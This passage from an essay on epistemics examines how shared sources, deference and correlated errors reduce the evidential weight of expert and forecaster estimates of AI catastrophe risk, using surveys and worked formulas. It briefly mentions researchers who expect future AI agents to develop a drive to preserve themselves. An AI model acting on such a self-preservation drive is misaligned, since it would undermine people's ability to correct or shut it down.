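| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

This is what you would expect if the people more familiar with the arguments had already taken them into account, so that the talk was shared evidence and told them little new. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, these people should also have been more worried than the newcomers before the talk, and they were not noticeably so. The audience was unusual, though. Its median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before the talk, so most sceptics probably did not attend.

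The talk also shows how quickly opinions can become dependent. Nine of the 15 people who knew only a little raised their estimates after hearing the same speaker. Anyone who polled them the following week and treated their higher estimates as nine independent reasons for concern would count one talk nine times.

The other view is that the camps judge the same evidence differently, and the support for it comes mostly from people who know the arguments well. After eight weeks in the 2023 study, each group could explain the other's position but had barely changed its own. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the sceptics also thought the world was more resilient to catastrophes, which is a judgment rather than a fact one side could look up and tell the other.

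Field also found that beliefs about AI cluster. People who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others thought future AI will be an agent that develops a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. If a person draws several conclusions from one picture of AI, those conclusions are not separate pieces of evidence, and everyone who shares the picture will make the same mistakes.

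People may also differ in which possibilities they are willing to consider. A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat literal extinction as a real possibility, because the case for it is harder to make to someone with cautious standards of evidence. If so, a researcher may give a probability when a survey asks for one without having seriously considered the outcome, and it would be a mistake to treat that number as the result of weighing evidence.

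O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. The other 97% may still think existential risk is more than negligible, since a person can believe that and worry more about criminals who are using AI now. In the earlier survey that Dietterich declined, half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.

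Both explanations are probably right, but about different people. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap between AI safety specialists and the average machine-learning researcher, but it can't explain much of the gap between specialists and sceptics who have spent 80 hours on the subject. So Carol should find out how much Sam has read before she decides how to update on his 1%. If he has never met the main arguments, she can expect his credence to change when he does, and she can learn little from it now about whether they are sound. If he has studied them and remains unconvinced, she can use his credence to check her own judgment of them.

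### Who defers to whom

People can also share an opinion because they got it from the same person. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people who say when they expect advanced AI, or who give their probability of an AI catastrophe, usually called p(doom), to add whose view they are relying on. It also invited readers to take a survey, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named up to three people they deferred to most on AI timelines in October 2022. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had published a widely read forecast.

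The survey probably understates how much people defer. The people respondents named may themselves defer to others on the list, and one respondent later suspected that they had been too eager to claim a view of their own, when they had picked up much of it from a group they spent time with. But anyone could take part, so the sample may not be typical even of those two forums. The survey also covers timelines rather than the risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't compare respondents with sceptics.

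To see how much deference could matter, imagine a camp of 1,000 people in which 300 hold one leading member's estimate, 200 hold a second leader's and 100 hold a third's. The other 400 have each made an estimate of their own. There are 403 different estimates, but a simple average gives three of them most of the weight. Even if all 403 had independent errors of the same typical size, the average would be only as accurate as that of about seven independent people:

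$$\frac{1}{0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+400\times0.001^2}\approx 7.1$$

If the 600 people say whom they are following, you can count each leader once and average the 403 estimates equally. That average is as accurate as 403 independent people could make it. So deferring does little harm as long as people say they are doing it.

Deference can also be partial. A sample statement in the post comes from an imaginary forecaster who spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's framework and got a median of 2030. If the framework has a flaw, it affects her answer and those of everyone else who used it. In *Broad Timelines*, a forecaster describes stating probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone, so that others don't defer to views he took from someone else. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from deference, because they come from talking to many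 people.

### What a camp of 1,000 is worth

Shared reading and shared mistakes reduce how much evidence a camp provides, even if nobody in it copies anyone. By the correlation formula, 1,000 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 3.3 independent opinions, and 50 such people count as about 3.2. With a correlation of 0.9, either group counts as about 1.1. So 50 people with a correlation of 0.3 provide nearly three times as much information as 1,000 with a correlation of 0.9.

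Counting the concerned camp as 3.3 opinions rather than 1.1 greatly changes the combined credence. Suppose the default is 1% and all 1,000 members of the camp report 20%. Someone who combined their reports should have a credence of 99.8% in a catastrophe if the correlation is 0.3, but only 26% if it is 0.9. Members who know how many people agree with them and still say 20% are either treating the whole camp as a single opinion or have already allowed for the others' views. If they are right to do so, two people like Carol and Sam are a fair model of the whole dispute.

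Language models are an extreme case of many opinions with few sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question from the AI researchers' survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among the human experts. Developers train these models on large and overlapping collections of text, so the models would probably agree whether or not that text is right about AI. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the text itself.

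Wide disagreement within a camp doesn't show that its members are independent. Suppose each person's error is a part shared by the whole camp plus a part of her own. If each error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the shared part has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the individual part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Only the individual part makes members disagree with each other, so a poll of the camp can't detect the shared part.

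The survey of 59 safety leaders fits a correlation of 0.3 between their errors as well as it fits one of 0.9. If their log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, the range from 14% to 50% for the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 1.35. With a correlation of 0.3, their common error would have a standard deviation of about 0.9, enough to make the camp's odds wrong by a factor of 2.4. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 4, enough to make the odds wrong by a factor of 57.

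### Measuring the dependence

The simplest precaution is to record estimates before people discuss them. Easwaran and colleagues point out that work on combining a group's opinions often assumes members have already explained their reasons and revised their views until nobody wants to change theirs again. By that stage, each opinion reflects the others' evidence.

It is too late to get such estimates from people who have followed the AI debate for years. Researchers could instead recruit people with no settled view, have them study the question separately, and record their credences before they meet. This would remove both borrowed opinions and selection by conclusion. Researchers could also assign different readings at random, as in Field's experiment but with days of study instead of minutes, to show how much a person's conclusion depends on which texts she reads first.

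Researchers could estimate how much evidence people share by comparing the sources those people cite. If Carol and Sam each list 20 sources and 12 appear on both lists, they share 60% of their sources. This is only a rough guide to shared evidence, because two books on different lists may make the same argument, and Carol may have built her view on an essay that Sam only skimmed. They could address both problems by listing arguments instead of titles and saying how much each one changed their view. Even a perfect list would not reveal shared errors of judgment, because two people with no sources in common can make the same mistake.

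To detect common errors, you need questions with known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, but that doesn't show whether they made the same errors. Two forecasters who are each wrong by ten points on every question have the same score, but their average is also wrong by ten points if they err in the same direction and exactly right if they err in opposite directions.

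The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. People from opposite camps can therefore share an error. But correlations on questions about AI progress may be a poor guide to the dispute about catastrophe, because forecasting a test score depends less on theory than forecasting whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

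The tournament's record is also short. Its 38 questions cover climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Even if all 38 were about AI, a measured correlation of 0.3 between two people's errors would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.57. Depending on where in that range the true correlation lay, a large camp could be worth anything from as many independent opinions as it has members down to fewer than two.
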